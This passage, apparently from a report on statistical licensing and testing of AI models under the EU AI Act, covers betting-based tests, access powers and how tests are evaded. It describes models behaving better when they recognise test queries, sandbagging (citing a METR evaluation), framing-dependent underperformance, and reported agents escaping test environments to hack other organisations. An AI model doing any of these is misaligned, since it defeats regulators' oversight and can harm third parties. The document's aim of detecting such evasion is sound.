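The scheme deters bad providers only if the licence limits what they want. Singh and colleagues describe it as a cap on the price of the service, which would not stop a provider that gives its model away and earns money from advertising. A cap on the number of users, or on total profit as in Bates and colleagues' version, would probably work better. A non-compliant provider that applies anyway may still receive a small licence, so the regulator also needs a ban where a single failure does serious harm.

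### Which requirements a licence scheme can enforce

Singh and colleagues ask when a regulator can design licences that attract every compliant provider and no others. In their model, the provider pays a fee C, and a licence can be worth at most R, which is larger than C. A licence is a continuous function π that assigns each possible piece of evidence z a value π(z) between 0 and R. The regulator publishes a menu of licences, and each provider picks one or stays out. The menu has to meet two conditions.

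- *Obedience*: for every non-compliant evidence distribution, every licence on the menu has an expected value of at most C.
- *Feasibility*: for every compliant evidence distribution, at least one licence on the menu has an expected value above C.

If every provider knows its own evidence distribution and cares only about expected profit, all the compliant ones enter and no others do. Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is closed if it contains all its limit points, and convex if it contains every mixture of two of its members.

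The "only if" half holds because the distributions that a menu deters always form a credal set. For any licence on the menu, the expected value under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of the two expected values. If neither is above C, the average isn't either, so the menu also deters the mixture. Because licences are continuous functions, the expected value under a limit of deterred distributions is also at most C, so the menu deters the limit too. If a menu deters exactly the non-compliant providers, the non-compliant distributions must therefore form a credal set.

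For the "if" half, suppose they do form a credal set, and let Q be a compliant distribution outside it. By a classical result, the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, there is a score h whose average under Q is higher than its highest average m under any non-compliant distribution. The regulator offers the licence

π(z) = C + a(h(z) − m),

with a positive number a small enough to keep π between 0 and R. Its expected value is at most C for every non-compliant provider and above C for a provider with distribution Q. The regulator puts one such licence on the menu for every compliant Q.

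A single answer is enough to enforce the 5% ceiling. With a fee of 10, the licence can pay 10.53 for an acceptable answer and nothing for an unacceptable one. The expected payout is 10 for a model that fails exactly 5% of the time and 10.32 for one that fails 2% of the time. The ceiling has to mean "below 5%" rather than "at most 5%", because the non-compliant set must include its boundary.

### Thresholds and checklists

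Under many requirements, some measure r of the evidence distribution must exceed a threshold τ. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists for every threshold if and only if r is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous. Quasi-convex means that a mixture of two distributions never has a higher r than both of them. Lower semicontinuous means that if distributions with r at most τ approach a limit, the limit also has r at most τ. The average of any continuous, bounded score has both properties, so a regulator can set a threshold for accuracy or average toxicity.

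A provider can sometimes meet a minimum standard for every group by choosing at random between models that each fail it. Suppose a model must answer at least 85% of questions correctly for each of two groups. One model scores 99% for the first group and 75% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that flips a coin to choose between them for each question scores 87% for both groups and passes.

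The same problem affects most checklists. A provider that has to meet several criteria is non-compliant if it fails any of them, so the non-compliant set is a union of several sets, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Suppose a regulator classes answers as good, useless or harmful, and requires fewer than 20% useless answers and fewer than 5% harmful ones. One model gives 30% useless answers and no harmful ones, and another gives 8% harmful answers and no useless ones, so each fails one criterion. An even mixture of the two gives 15% useless and 4% harmful answers, and passes both. Requiring a provider to meet only one of several criteria avoids the problem, because the non-compliant set is then an intersection of convex sets, which is convex.

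Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant, although this excludes some compliant providers. In this example, that means giving one point for a useless answer and four for a harmful one, with a limit of 0.2 points per answer on average. The mixture scores 0.31 and fails. A single model with 15% useless and 2% harmful answers scores 0.23 and also fails, although it meets both original criteria. The regulator could instead choose a different measure from the start, such as a weighted average of the groups' accuracies.

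### Licences for a long series of answers

When answers arrive one by one and the requirement is that the average of a score h exceed τ, Singh and colleagues use the licence

π = min{C × (1 + λ₁(h(z₁) − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(h(zₙ) − τ)), R}.

The licence is worth the fee multiplied by the wealth of a betting test, up to the cap. The provider chooses the stakes λ under the test's usual rules.

They offer another licence for a provider that declares its evidence distribution P̃ in advance. The regulator finds P\*, the non-compliant distribution nearest to P̃ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each answer z multiplies the licence by P̃(z)/P\*(z). If the provider declares a 2% failure rate under the 5% ceiling, P\* has a 5% failure rate, so each failure again multiplies the licence by 0.4 and each pass by 1.032.

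The proof that this licence deters non-compliant providers has a gap. In the proof, P\* is the distribution nearest to the provider's true distribution. For a non-compliant provider, that nearest distribution is its own, so the factor averages exactly 1. But the regulator does not know the true distribution, and if it could find this P\*, it would already know whether the provider complied.

The proof can be repaired by measuring from the declared distribution instead. Let P be any non-compliant distribution, and move a small share t of the way from P\* to P. Because the set is convex, the mixture (1 − t)P\* + tP is also non-compliant, so it cannot be nearer to P̃ than P\* is. The divergence therefore cannot fall as t rises from zero. Its rate of change at t = 0 is

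1 − Σ P(z) × P̃(z)/P\*(z),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The sum must therefore be at most 1, and it is exactly the average factor for a provider whose true distribution is P. The licence is safe whatever the provider declares, and the cap can only reduce its value. This argument works if there are finitely many possible answers and P\* gives each of them a positive probability.

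The repair fails if the set of banned models is not convex. Suppose the regulator has banned only two models, with failure rates of 25% and 75%, and a provider declares 50%. Both banned models are equally near the declared one, so either can serve as P\*, and we use the 25% model. The licence then doubles in value after a failure and loses a third of its value after a success. A provider that runs the banned 75% model expects its licence to be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2/3 ≈ 1.67 times the fee after one answer.

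### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulated evidence with three possible outcomes and banned three distributions, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider picked one of the three at random for each draw, so each outcome came up a third of the time. A naive regulator, which compared the data with each banned distribution separately, granted the provider a valuable licence, while a regulator that also banned all mixtures of the three did not. The naive regulator made no statistical error, because the mixture differs from each of the three distributions and the regulator had not banned the mixture itself.

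The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on different backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider trained its model in the ordinary way, while the compliant provider used a method that reduces errors in the group the model classifies least accurately. The regulator defined the non-compliant set as all mixtures of the non-compliant provider's model with random guessing, which is convex by construction.

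The fee was 15 and the cap 250, and the regulator used the first 300 samples to find P\*. After that, the value of the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other provider's never recovered the fee. The difference came from hard pictures, such as water birds on land. But the non-compliant set contained only the model under test and diluted versions of it. A model that relied on backgrounds in a different way could fall outside the set, and the licence might not deter its provider.

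The third experiment limited the gap in approval rates between two groups to 60 percentage points. A two-sided limit on the gap is not convex, so the licence instead used the share of pairs, with one applicant from each group, in which the two applicants get different decisions. This share is never smaller than the gap, so a licence that requires it to be below 60% deters every provider whose gap is 60 points or more. It also deters some compliant providers. Providers with gaps of up to about 45 points took part, but those with a gap of 50 points sometimes stayed out.

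Because the limit is generous, it is easy to miss how many fair models the substitute can exclude. A perfectly fair model that approves half of each group gives different decisions in 50% of pairs. With a limit of five points, it would not get the licence, and neither would any other fair model that approves between about 3% and 97% of applicants.

### What independent answers change

The "only if" half of the theorem concerns the expected value of a licence on a single draw of evidence. With several independent answers from the same model, the expected value involves products of probabilities. The expected value under a mixture of distributions is then no longer the average of the expected values under each, so convexity is no longer necessary. The power-one theorem of Ram and Ramdas in the previous section requires the null set to be weakly compact but does not require it to be convex.

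In the earlier example, the two banned models have failure rates of 25% and 75%. With a fee of 10, the previous section's bet on pairs of answers becomes a licence that pays 13.33 if the two answers score differently and 8 if they score the same. The expected payout is exactly 10 for either banned model and 10.67 for an honest model that fails half the time. Only the honest model's expected payout exceeds the fee, even though the banned set is not convex.

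A similar licence works for a checklist of criteria. The regulator runs one wealth process for each criterion, as in the test for compliance with a limit on the gap between groups, and sets the licence's value to the smallest wealth multiplied by the fee. If a model fails any criterion, the expected value of its licence is at most the fee. If it meets every criterion by some margin, every wealth grows with suitable bets, and so does the licence's value. With enough answers, a licence of this kind for the gap between groups admits the fair models that the substitute statistic excluded.

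These licences work only if the provider uses one model for the whole test. The table below gives the expected value of the pair licence for a provider that owns only the two banned models.

| How the provider answers | Expected value (fee 10) |
|---|---|
| One model throughout | 10.00 |
| A coin flip before each pair | 10.00 |
| A coin flip before each answer | 10.67 |
| The 25% model first, then the 75% model | 11.33 |

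A provider that alternates between banned models earns more than an honest one. Compactness is enough if the provider must keep one model, but a regulator that has to deter every pattern of switching again needs convexity. If no sequence of banned models is profitable under a licence, then choosing between them by coin flip before each answer is not profitable on average either. The answers then look like those of an honest model that fails half the time, so a provider with that honest model cannot profit.

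A provider could prove that it keeps the same system by depositing a copy, as described in the section on substitution. But the deposited system may still choose at random between models before each answer. A tester cannot use queries to distinguish such a system from a single model with the same average behaviour, as with the two biased models in the section on group gaps.

If the rule caps harmful answers, choosing the model by coin flip probably leaves users no worse off. A regulator enforcing a rule against bias may still want to ban systems that choose this way. To do so using queries alone, it must also ban every individual model that produces the same distribution of evidence. Otherwise it has to look inside the system or require providers to disclose how they choose between models.

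### Providers that are unsure or dislike risk

The analysis so far assumes that providers know whether they comply. This is more reasonable for AI than for drugs, since a provider can query its own model as often as it likes before applying, but it will not always hold. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) studies applicants that know only the probability that their product is good. The regulator approves a product if its p-value is below a threshold. Nobody pays the fee without a reasonable chance of approval, so applying shows some confidence that the product is good. Shi and colleagues use this to bound the share of approvals that are wrong.

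In a simple case, the fee is 10, the market is worth 1,000, and a compliant model always passes. A provider that cares only about expected profit applies if its chance of approval is at least 1%. With an error limit of 0.5%, it will apply even if it is about 99.5% sure that its model is non-compliant. If every applicant were this unlikely to comply, half of all approvals would be wrong. To guarantee that at most 10% are wrong, the regulator would need an error limit of about 0.1%. A limit just below 1% deters only providers that are certain or almost certain that they don't comply.

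Many companies also dislike risk. Bates and colleagues show that this does not weaken deterrence, because a gamble that does not pay on average is even less attractive to someone who dislikes risk. But risk aversion may also keep compliant providers away, especially small ones. Suppose a provider values each doubling of its capital equally. With capital of 20, it will pay a fee of 10 for a chance at a prize of 1,000 only if its chance of success is at least 15%, compared with 1.4% if its capital is 1,000. Singh and colleagues also warn that putting the burden of proof on providers could strengthen large incumbents.

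Subsidies could help. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that refunds part of a developer's testing costs if its product is approved. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, this protocol raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard protocols that test in one go. A regulator that combined refunds with licences would have to count the refund as part of the licence's value, because a non-compliant provider that passes by luck receives it too.

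### Letting the provider decide when to stop

A provider that can choose when the test ends will try to stop when its results look best. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) characterises the contracts that deter non-compliant providers under any stopping rule. If the provider receives its whole reward at the end, the reward divided by the fee must be an e-process, which is the general form of a wealth process. A licence worth the fee multiplied by wealth therefore remains safe when the provider chooses the stopping time.

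Providers may want to start selling before the test is over, and a regulator cannot easily take back what they have already earned. Even so, basing the licence's value on the highest wealth reached so far would be a costly mistake. With a fee of 10 and a cap of 1,000, such a licence would be worth about 55 to the provider of a model whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling, if the test ran long enough.

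Chugg and colleagues instead let the provider earn set amounts when its wealth reaches certain milestones. By Ville's inequality, a non-compliant provider's wealth reaches a level *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so if it may earn *r* at that level, it earns at most *r*/*a* from that milestone on average. The regulator can choose any milestones and amounts for which these averages add up to no more than the fee. With a fee of 10, it could allow earnings of 50 when wealth reaches 10 and a further 500 when it reaches 100, since 50/10 + 500/100 = 10. The provider gets early access to part of the market, but at a wealth of 100 it has earned 550 instead of 1,000.

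How a provider should bet depends on how strongly it prefers early income. In simulations of milestone payments, the bet with the fastest long-run growth earned patient providers at least 98% of the best possible value, but earned very impatient ones as little as 63%. The regulator's protection holds for any betting strategy, so a provider's impatience does not weaken it.

Under these contracts, the provider pays one fee at the start. Bates and colleagues' multi-stage licence lets the provider pay a further fee for each new round of testing. The regulator adds that fee to the current value of the licence and multiplies the total by the round's e-value. This arrangement suits tests in which every query costs money, but the number of rounds has to be fixed in advance.

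### Exaggerated claims

A licence can deter non-compliant providers without giving compliant ones a reason to report their failure rates honestly. Suppose a provider with a failure rate of 2% can declare any rate below the 5% ceiling, and the value of its licence depends on the declared rate and the results of 100 test answers. If it declares 2%, its licence is worth 65 on average. If it declares that its model never fails, it has a 13% chance of giving 100 answers without a failure and receiving a licence worth the full 1,000, which averages 133. The same claim would bring a provider at the 5% ceiling only 6 on average, less than the fee of 10. The licence therefore still deters non-compliant providers, but the regulator learns nothing from the declaration.

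Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, designs menus that make an honest declaration the provider's single best choice. He also requires every licence to be *admissible*, meaning that the regulator could not make it more generous for any result without giving some non-compliant provider an expected profit.

For the average of a score between 0 and 1, he proves that no such menu exists if the licence depends on only one answer. Every admissible licence then has the form C × (1 + λ(x − c)), where x is the score and c is the threshold. All compliant providers prefer the largest λ, so their choices reveal nothing about their quality.

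Two independent answers are enough. The provider declares an average m, and the licence is

C × (1 + k(x − c)(1 + my)/√(1 + m²)),

where x and y are the two scores and k is a small constant that keeps the licence positive. The factor x − c makes the licence profitable on average only for compliant providers. The factor with y rewards an accurate declaration, because its average is highest when m equals the true average. Like the licence on pairs of answers, this one works because the expected value of a product of independent scores is the product of their expected values.

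The incentive to be honest can be extremely weak. With a threshold of 95% and a true average of 98%, a provider that claims 100% loses less than two millionths of the fee on these two answers, which is less than $16 on a fee of $10 million. A provider with any reason to exaggerate, such as publicity, would probably ignore this loss.

Ramdas also proves that if scores can be arbitrarily negative, a licence that deters every non-compliant provider cannot be profitable for any compliant one. This matches the previous section's result on unlimited losses. He assumes that providers care only about expected earnings and make their declaration before a test of fixed length. He leaves open what happens when a provider chooses both what to declare and when to stop the test.

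## The European Commission's power to test general-purpose models, and the limits of black-box access

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to make companies submit their *general-purpose models* for testing. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, exercises this power. The Commission may demand far more than black-box access, but the Act contains few requirements that a statistical test could enforce.

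### When the Commission may test, and what it may demand

*Article 92*, which the European Commission publishes online, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The Office may check whether the provider meets its obligations, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it doesn't have to suspect a breach to do so. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

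The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a page on the nonprofit's website about the Act. The Commission may ask for access through the *API*, the interface that customers' programs use, and for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is answering. In general, it can demand whatever access the provider's own employees have, and more.

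Each access decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline, and it may set a minimum speed. Speed matters when testing for rare failures because certifying a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million answers without a failure. A regulator with 30 days would need to collect more than one answer per second continuously.

Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. This presumably covers limits on the number of queries and automatic bans on accounts that send suspicious prompts. The Commission may also order a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's queries, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

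The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) found the draft's criteria weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who worked in the industry during the previous three years. But he also proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028, because so few qualified evaluators work outside AI companies. The final text added a declaration of interests, which he had also requested.

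A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act and to incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

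In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on a provisional finding of a breach. A wealth process would suit a system that requires less proof for this temporary measure than for a fine. For instance, the Commission could order the temporary measure when wealth reaches 10 and impose a fine only when it reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, a compliant provider would then face the temporary measure with probability at most 10% and the fine with probability at most 1%.

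### No evaluation announced so far

The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

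In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already questioned whether the Act applied.

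### Duties to follow a process and duties to reach a level

Most duties of providers of general-purpose models concern what the company does, and only indirectly how its model behaves. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

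A provider can do all of this carefully and still release a model that often helps hackers, while a provider that does none of it can release a harmless model. A test based on queries has to give the same verdict to any two models that behave alike, so it can't enforce a duty to assess risks, which depends on what the provider did before release. The Commission has to enforce such a duty by reading documents and questioning staff.

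Queries can still test what providers claim. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission could ask a provider how often its model complies with a specified kind of harmful request, then test the answer, since a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine under Article 101. If the provider states a rate of at most 1% and the true rate is 3%, a test for violation with α = 5% and the right bet refutes the statement after about 230 to 310 queries on average.

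The weakness is that the provider sets its own requirement. It can state a lenient figure, or reply that it has never measured the rate. An honest mistake in a careful study might also go unpunished, because a fine requires intent or negligence.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software and some medical devices, come closer to setting a measurable level. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring it. But no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling seems to specify what level is appropriate, or even which measure of accuracy to use. The choice of measure matters a lot because if 1% of patients have a disease, a screening program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate even though it misses every case.

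Article 15 also requires providers to state their systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use (Future of Life Institute's edition). The declared accuracy is probably the most testable number in the Act. If a provider declares 95% accuracy and the true figure is 90%, the worked example in the first section applies unchanged, and a test for violation needs about 145 to 180 queries. To be useful, the declaration would also have to name the population of inputs it covers.

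None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the change.

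The same regulation added a ban that is already close to a rule about how systems behave. Since December 2026, providers may not market systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

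"Sufficiently" has no numerical definition, so a regulator would have to choose a threshold before it could run a statistical test. For example, it could call an outcome reproducible if a given prompt produces it in at least one attempt in ten. Testers also need legal permission to produce the material, so the regulation's preamble says that the ban on child sexual abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence.

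### A population and a way to score answers

Even when a requirement sets a clear number, the regulator needs more than the right to query the model, because it first has to choose the population of inputs to test.

Choosing which population of queries to test is hard for general-purpose models because people use them for almost anything. The Commission could ask a provider for a random sample of real queries with personal details removed, or collect queries from volunteers, and record the choice before testing. Customers' queries don't cover every risk, however. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in the companies' own tests, so even a perfect sample of customer queries would have missed them. Testing for that risk requires a separate population, such as long tasks inside a simulated computer network.

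Somebody also has to score the answers, and scoring errors shift the measured failure rate however many queries the regulator makes. Suppose the ceiling is 5%, and a scoring program wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers and misses 20% of unacceptable ones. A model that fails 4% of the time complies, but its measured rate is

0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 5.1%,

so a test for violation with power one will eventually reject it.

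People can estimate the program's errors by rechecking a random sample of its scores. If the program flags at most 2% of acceptable answers, a compliant model's measured rate can be at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%, so the test for violation should use 6.9% as its threshold. If the program misses at most 20% of unacceptable answers, every violating model has a measured rate above 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so the test for compliance should use 4%. A model whose measured rate lies between these thresholds may never get a verdict, and only better scoring can narrow the range. The test's error limit must also cover any remaining uncertainty about the program's error rates.

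Tests of dangerous knowledge are especially hard to score because the judge has to know whether the instructions for a weapon would work. Few people know this, and nobody can try the instructions out to check.

### The same model for testers and customers

The Commission's test results apply to what customers use only if customers get the model it tested. Most of the substitution tests described earlier need a reference copy of the model, which is hard to obtain if the model is closed. Regulation 2026/1755 largely removes this obstacle by allowing the Commission to demand the weights and access to the servers. To reduce the risk of theft, the Commission can run the copy under the provider's supervision or in a secure facility. It can then compare the copy's answers with those that customers receive.

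If a provider gave the Commission a specially prepared model, that would probably count as a failure to provide access, and so carry a fine. To detect the substitution, the Commission can send the same prompts through its official access and through ordinary customer accounts, and bet on a difference between the answers.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a version of a model that differs from the public one. Uuk explains that they want to test the model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and with them to learn what risk remains for the public. He asked the Commission to write both versions into the regulation. The final text doesn't mention them, but employee-level access should usually include a version without safeguards. The Commission then needs a separate verdict for each version, since a dangerous answer from the unprotected model doesn't prove that customers can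 get one.

### Queries that look like ordinary traffic

Like Volkswagen, a provider could sell the same system to everyone and make it behave better when it detects a test.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of ordinary queries, twice the 5% ceiling, but never on a query that it or its provider recognises as a test. The result then depends on the share of test queries they recognise. These figures assume α = 5% and a bettor who guesses the measured rate correctly.

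| Share of test queries recognised | Measured failure rate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | violation after about 145 queries |
| 25% | 7.5% | violation after about 520 queries |
| 50% | 5% | no verdict |
| 80% | 2% | approval after about 250 queries |

In the last row, the regulator approves a model that fails twice as often as the rule allows. The error limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the failure rate on the queries the regulator sends. The regulator also can't detect the problem from the answers alone, since a model that really fails 2% of the time would produce the same record.

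Official access makes tests easier to recognise. A request under Article 92 must state its purpose and reasons and set the period for access, so the provider knows roughly what the Commission will look for and when. Uuk supports the power to switch off logging because it stops the provider from watching the tests and adapting the model to them. But an account with logging switched off is easy to recognise, and a program could treat it differently without recording anything.

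A regulator can disguise its tests better by using ordinary accounts. Regulation 2019/1020, which sets the EU's general rules on market surveillance, lets national authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely for AI systems. Article 92 contains no such provision for general-purpose models, though the AI Office could presumably buy an ordinary subscription. The most convincing test queries would probably be lightly edited copies of real ones, sent at a normal pace from many accounts. This limits the size of the test, because a regulator that needs three million answers would struggle to pass as a normal customer.

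### New questions and new versions

If a provider learns the test questions, it can train its model to answer them well. The results then describe the model's performance only on those questions, not on the population they were drawn from. The regulator should therefore draw new questions for every test, and the logging rule helps keep them secret until the test.

The provider, however, has a right to defend itself, so the Commission must give it every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, apart from confidential passages. The Commission must also generally show the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts the rest of the file, except for internal documents. A provider is therefore likely to see at least some of the test questions behind an adverse finding. If it then says it has fixed the model, the Commission should check this with new questions drawn from the same population.

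Switching off logging also leaves the provider without its own record of the test. A betting test is valid only if the regulator keeps every result, and the provider would have to trust that the Commission had done so. As the test proceeds, the Commission could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan and of each day's results with a third party. The provider's experts could later check that nobody had dropped or altered anything, without seeing the questions in advance.

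Providers also update their models, sometimes during a test. A test for violation can handle this if its null hypothesis is that every version complies. In a test for compliance, pooling answers from different versions can lead the regulator to approve a version that doesn't comply. For example, in the bet on a 2% failure rate under a 5% ceiling, a good model might bring the bettor's wealth to 19 before the provider replaces it with one that fails 8% of the time. Two clean answers would push the wealth past 20, so the regulator has an 85% chance of approving the new model after those two answers, because of the old model's record.

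The regulator should therefore restart at a wealth of 1 for each version, which requires knowing about each change. Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't deal with updates during an evaluation. But an access decision can set conditions, so the Commission could require the provider to freeze the tested version, or to announce each update and give it a version number. It could use the sequential tests for substitution to check that the provider complies. After approval, the provider would need to be under a continuing duty to report changes, which an access decision for a single evaluation probably can't impose.

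### When a model responds to the framing of a task

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected the emissions test. A language model may behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it, because its responses depend on the query, which can contain clues about who is asking and why.

Uuk raises this possibility too, and asks for longer evaluation periods partly so that evaluators can develop techniques that allow for it.

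A model's measured success rate might also depend on how the regulator describes the tasks. Suppose a model would complete 16% of a set of coding tasks if the regulator presented them as ordinary research, but only 10% if it presented them as safety research. To detect such a difference, the regulator can present tasks in pairs, one in each framing, and bet on the difference with the payout 1 + λD from the section on group gaps. In this example, the regulator needs about 375 pairs if the results are independent and the bettor knows the right λ.

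The problem is worst in tests of dangerous capabilities, where queries can prove that a capability exists much more easily than they can rule one out. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test is capable of one, whatever the framing, but a model that fails may be either unable or holding back. Uuk notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the setup of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance.

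A regulator can reduce the problem by presenting each task in several framings and requiring the model to meet the standard in all of them. Each framing then becomes a named group with its own wealth process. This approach covers only the framings the regulator thinks of, the same limitation as the EPA's special tests on cars. It is also unclear whether a provider could be fined for a difference it never intended. The Commission might argue negligence if the provider could have looked for such differences and didn't.

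### The dispute over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case against relying on queries, argues that an auditor with the weights can search for failures far more effectively than one who can only query the model. She can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. She can study the model's internal activity, and train it further to find out whether it has abilities that its refusals hide. Documentation, training data and the company's own test results also help her decide where to look. According to the paper, an audit without any of this can give false reassurance.

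Uuk makes the same case for the Commission's powers. He cites Charnock and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators typically get only black-box access. He argues that this makes their evaluations less rigorous and gives others less reason to trust them.

Cen and Alur, by contrast, support black-box access with the point that most other kinds of access reveal less about the product on sale. Much of the disagreement depends on what the requirement covers. If it caps the share of harmful answers that customers receive, a random sample of those answers is direct evidence, and nobody can yet calculate the failure rate from the model's weights with a guaranteed error limit. If the Commission wants to know what a model could do once somebody removes its safeguards, or whether it is performing below its ability, the answers customers receive are weak evidence, and Casper and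 colleagues are right that black-box access is insufficient.

Companies can also object that giving more people access to the weights makes theft more likely, and a stolen model could do more harm than the violation under investigation. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through systems that let them run calculations without copying the weights. Regulation 2026/1755 requires experts to follow security protocols but leaves the choice of arrangement to each access decision.

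The Commission would also have trouble defending in court a fine based on an unusual pattern in a model's internal activity, because such a pattern does not in itself breach any rule. It would do better to use the weights to find failures and then prove them with queries. Under a zero-tolerance rule, a single confirmed failure proves a breach, however the auditor found it. If the rule instead caps the failure rate, the auditor can use the weights to identify a topic where the model does badly, and then draw ordinary questions on that topic at random. She would learn little about that rate from a strange string of characters that no customer would type, even if it reliably produces a harmful answer.

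Deeper access could also reduce the work of testing for rare failures, since an auditor who understands how a failure arises doesn't have to wait for it to appear in millions of answers. But if she searches the weights and finds nothing, there is no limit on the probability that her result is wrong. The same is true of a search for badly served groups that finds none.

Even to enforce a simple ceiling on harmful answers, the regulator will probably need some access beyond queries. The provider's code, servers and update records could help it check whether customers get the tested model, whether the system treats auditors differently and whether the provider has changed the system since the last test. An evaluator who can read the code that routes queries may find a special rule for the Commission's account in an afternoon, while a disguised test might need thousands of queries to detect the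 rule's effects.

The AI Office is considering a form of access that would allow this. It plans to hold an online workshop in January 2027 on *embedded evaluations*, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, lists questions for discussion, including how long access should last, who settles disputes about its scope, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact the evaluators' reports.
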